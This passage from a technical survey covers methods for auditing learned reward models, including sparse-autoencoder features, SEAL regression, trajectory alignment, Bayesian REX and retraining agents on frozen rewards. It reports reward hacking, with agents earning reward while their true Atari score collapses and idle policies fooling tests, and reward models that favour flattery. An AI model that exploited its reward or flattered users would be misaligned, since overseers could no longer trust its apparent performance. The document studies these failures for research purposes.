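An edit can also repair a reward. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each of the robot's attempts, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place. This hid the movement of the wrong drawer from Robometer. Training on the edited images raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, an increase that could be chance. On the real robot, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after training on the unedited images. The repair required a simulator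 that could redraw the scene, and the researchers had to know which objects were irrelevant.

Another option is a reward model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) warns that this can reduce performance.

### Looking for features inside the network

Researchers can also search a reward model's internal calculations for clues they hadn't thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks these calculations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A researcher looks at examples that activate a feature to guess its meaning, then switches the feature off to see how the reward changes.

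*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied this to a chatbot reward model with about 7 billion parameters, using six autoencoders with about 32,000 features each. Several features that strongly affected the reward were superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France raised its score. Telling users they were right also raised scores, and including web addresses lowered them. Switching off the matching features shrank these effects but rarely eliminated them, so those features were only part of the cause.

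A commenter traced the reward model's penalty for web addresses to the training data by counting pairs in which only one answer contained an address. People had preferred the answer with the address in 199 pairs and the other answer in 940. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the best-fitting penalty would be log(940/199), or about 1.55. The reward model could learn this penalty even if nobody disliked web addresses. The same kind of count would be easy to run on inferred preferences, for example by checking how often standing still appears only in the demonstration.

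Another commenter asked whether using the autoencoders worked better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing the cause of the high scores and testing the guess with an edit. The reply was that features help people come up with guesses and check whether an edit accidentally changed something else. The post includes no test comparing the two approaches.

*SteerRM* (2026) instead creates pairs of answers that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them without retraining the reward model. For inferred preferences, the hard part would be creating such pairs, for example by having people and agents produce exactly the same result. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses autoencoders to detect when a reward model relies on unstable features, and suggests monitoring those features while an agent trains.

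### Estimating the reward for each feature

Looking at one clue at a time can mislead when clues occur together. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, estimate many effects at once. They studied an open reward model for chatbots and the 160,800 pairs of dialogues on which people had marked their preferences. A language model labelled each dialogue for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were intended, and the other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were "spoilers" that the reward model might have learned by accident. The researchers then fitted

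reward = baseline for the prompt + the sum of (weight × feature)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A harmless answer earned 2.09 more than a harmful one with otherwise identical features, and an eloquent answer earned 0.81 more than one that wasn't. Before training on these preferences, the weights had been −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. Training had therefore moved the reward in the intended direction, but eloquence still counted.

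To apply this to inferred preferences, a researcher could include success and source as features. With only these two, the regression would give the same gaps as the four-cell audit, 0.75 and 3.51 in the worked example. Adding features for pauses, camera smoothness and clip length could then show what explains the gap due to source.

Revel and colleagues also found that the reward model disagreed with the human choice in 26% of pairs. Some of these disagreements may have been reasonable. The language model that labelled the features agreed with people on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked against the human choice both before and after training. When preferences are inferred, some disagreement with the labels would even be a good sign, because some labels are wrong about the task.

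In a further test, rewording 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning lowered the reward model's agreement with people from 74% to 71%. The main cause was tone. Making the preferred answer less positive raised the odds of a new disagreement by 13%.

The method can only measure features that someone has listed, and Revel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no systematic way to list the unintended ones. Some of the labels also differed between language models.

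### Comparing rankings without training an agent

Several recent methods evaluate a reward model by comparing its ranking of behaviour with another ranking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced one called the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person compares pairs of attempts, and a program checks which attempt in each pair gets the higher total reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

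coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward ties, and Y counts pairs that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

The choice of pairs determines whether this check can detect a reward for manner. Suppose a person who cares only about success judges four pairs, comparing each kind of success in the worked example with each kind of failure. The ideal reward for the later agent gets three pairs right but ranks a stylish failure above a plain success, so its coefficient is 0.5. A reward for style alone gets one pair right, one wrong and ties the other two, so its coefficient is 0. But if every pair compares a stylish success with a plain failure, both rewards score a perfect 1. Early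 in training, labelling demonstrations as better produces mostly pairs of this kind.

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, replace most of the human judgements with a series of policies:

1. They start with recordings of an expert and of a worse policy, and train a copy of the worse one.
2. They use the expert's recordings to estimate how valuable each action is.
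3. They improve the copy in small steps, which produces a series of policies ending near the expert.
4. They check whether the candidate reward ranks these policies in the same order.

The new method's score also lies between −1 and 1. In a task where an agent must find a key and open a door, the true reward scored 0.98. Adding a small bonus for visiting an irrelevant square lowered the score to 0.64, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.48. The trajectory alignment coefficient was 1 for all three rewards because each still ranked the expert above the worse policy. In HalfCheetah, the new method's corresponding scores were 0.99, 0.75 and 0.52.

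However, this method would probably miss a reward for manner. It assumes that the expert's behaviour is the best possible, so later policies in the series resemble the expert more closely in every respect. If the expert jumps between trees, so will the later policies. A reward for jumping would therefore put the policies in the right order and get a high score. Wang and colleagues describe a high score as closer to a necessary sign of quality than a sufficient one, because it applies only to behaviour in the recordings.

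### Testing a policy against many possible rewards

Many different rewards can fit the same comparisons. If those rewards disagree about a policy, its high score under any one of them shouldn't be trusted. Brown and colleagues built a test on this idea, called Bayesian REX:

1. A network learns to summarise each game image as 64 numbers, partly from ranked demonstrations and partly from other tasks, such as predicting how much time separates two images.
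2. The researchers freeze this network and define the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers.
3. A program samples 200,000 sets of weights, choosing weights more often if they fit the rankings well under the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. It runs the policy and calculates its total reward under every set of weights.
5. It reports the average total and the 5th percentile, which 95% of the sampled rewards exceed.

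A policy that earns a high average but a very low 5th percentile is suspicious. The test takes little compute because a policy's total reward is also a weighted sum, so the same recorded games can be reused for every set of weights. Sampling 100,000 sets took about five minutes on a laptop.

The researchers tried to fool the test with a policy that did nothing. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, it survived almost 100,000 steps without scoring, so even a tiny reward per step added up to a large total. The table compares this policy with partly trained agents and, in Breakout, also with an agent trained on a reward sampled by the method.

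| Game | Policy | True score | Average learned reward | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained agent | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Doing nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Seaquest | Best partly trained agent | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Doing nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained agent | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Agent trained on learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
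| Breakout | Doing nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |

In Beam Rider, the 5th percentile revealed that the policy that did nothing was bad. In Seaquest it did not reveal this problem at all, because nearly all the sampled rewards gave doing nothing a very high score. In Breakout it was lowest for the best player, because that agent had reached parts of the game that no demonstration showed, and the sampled rewards scored it very differently.

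Ranking a few more recordings by hand corrected both errors. In Seaquest, adding one correctly ranked recording of doing nothing lowered that policy's 5th percentile to −578.2. In Breakout, the researchers ranked one game by the strong agent above all the demonstrations and one game of doing nothing below them. The 5th percentiles became 289.1 for the strong agent and −13.5 for doing nothing.

The test also overrated an agent trained on a learned reward in Beam Rider. Over 2,000 steps, this agent scored 649 points, against 2,135 for an agent trained on the true score, but the 5th percentile of its estimates was higher (38.1 against 19.5). The low end of the estimates can therefore be misleading for policies trained on the learned reward.

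For a reward learned from inferred preferences, this test would be most useful early in training. Rewards for success and rewards for looking human both fit the labels then, so their scores would differ for an agent that succeeds in its own manner, which would show that a person needs to look. When demonstrations are compared with a later agent's behaviour, manner predicts the labels much better than success does, so the sampled rewards might all give similar but wrong scores.

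Brown and colleagues also used the method to compare kinds of label in 100 small grid worlds. In one test, the program labelled perfect demonstrations as better than random behaviour. In another, it ranked random runs by their true reward. The table shows how much less reward the resulting policy earned than the best possible one.

| Number of demonstrations | Perfect, labelled better than random behaviour | Random, ranked by true reward |
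|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.051 | 1.779 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| 30 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

The automatic labels were much better with only a few demonstrations. With ten or more, ranking random behaviour worked better than labelling perfect behaviour as superior.

### Training a new agent on the frozen reward

The most direct test of a reward is to freeze it, train a new agent on it from scratch and measure how well the agent does the task. This is also the slowest test, because it requires a full training run, preferably several, and an independent measure of success, such as a person watching the results.

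Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on the finished reward model from the most successful run of each of their nine Atari games. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had learned alongside the reward model, even though a finished model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The reward they received rose during training while their true score collapsed, which means they had found ways to earn the reward without playing well.

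Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the reward model only when they froze it. During ordinary training, the judge could mark an exploit as bad once it became common in the agent's play, and the reward model would learn from the correction. This supports collecting judgements throughout training rather than relying on the automatic preference for demonstrations, which would penalise the agent's new successes along with its exploits.

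The automatic labels had helped in the same three games, but that doesn't show that the labels caused the exploitation. The researchers didn't report the same test for reward models trained without the labels, and the difficulty of exploring these games could explain both why the labels helped and why the exploitation occurred.

McKinney and colleagues studied failures of this kind in HalfCheetah, training 50 new agents for each setting. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Training the original agent for longer improved its performance but made the new agents worse. The researchers suspect that a well-trained agent produces too few recordings of mediocre behaviour for the reward model to guide an untrained one. They saw no such effect in small grid worlds.

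In one of those grid worlds, an agent earned reward for staying inside a room. Some reward models gave mistakenly high scores to places outside the room, which the original agent rarely visited, and new agents went there. With a single reward model, some new agents did substantially better than the original, but almost as many did substantially worse. Averaging five reward models made the mistakes smaller, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

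McKinney and colleagues generated all their comparisons from the true reward, with realistic mistakes, so a new agent can fail even if the reward hasn't captured anyone's manner. To interpret a failure, researchers should also check whether the learned reward rose during training. If it didn't, the algorithm may have failed, or the reward may be almost the same for everything, as the reward from an ideal discriminator is once the agent matches the demonstrator.

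A new agent's success doesn't show that the reward captures the task either. If the agent can copy the demonstrator closely enough, a reward for manner will also teach it the task. A harder test is to train the agent where copying no longer works. For DIP-RL, researchers could start the new agent in a different part of the forest, or give it different camera controls, and count the logs it collects. Bahdanau and colleagues' agent passed a test of this kind when it had to rearrange blocks after some had become immovable.

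### Which failures each check can catch

| Check | Fixed visual differences | False negatives | Exploitation during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell audit | Yes, as a gap due to source | Yes, if it includes recent agent successes | Only exploits that someone has already recorded |
| Edited images | Yes, if someone edits the right detail | No | Can suggest an exploit but not whether an agent will use it |
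| Features inside the network | Often, if the feature is recognisable | No | Possibly, if researchers monitor features during training |
| Regression on labelled features | Yes, if the labels include the difference or the source | Yes, if the labels include success and source | No |
| Agreement with a person's rankings | Only if some pairs set a human failure against an agent success | Only with the same kind of pair | Only exploits that appear in the pairs |
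| Automatically ranked policies | No | No | Sometimes, if the exploit changes the order of the policies |
| Many possible rewards | Only if the sampled rewards disagree about the difference | Only if the sampled rewards disagree about the agent's successes | Sometimes: yes in Beam Rider, no in Seaquest |
| New agent on the frozen reward | Shows the harm but not the cause | Shows the harm, unless the agent can succeed by copying | Yes, if training lasts long enough to find the exploit |
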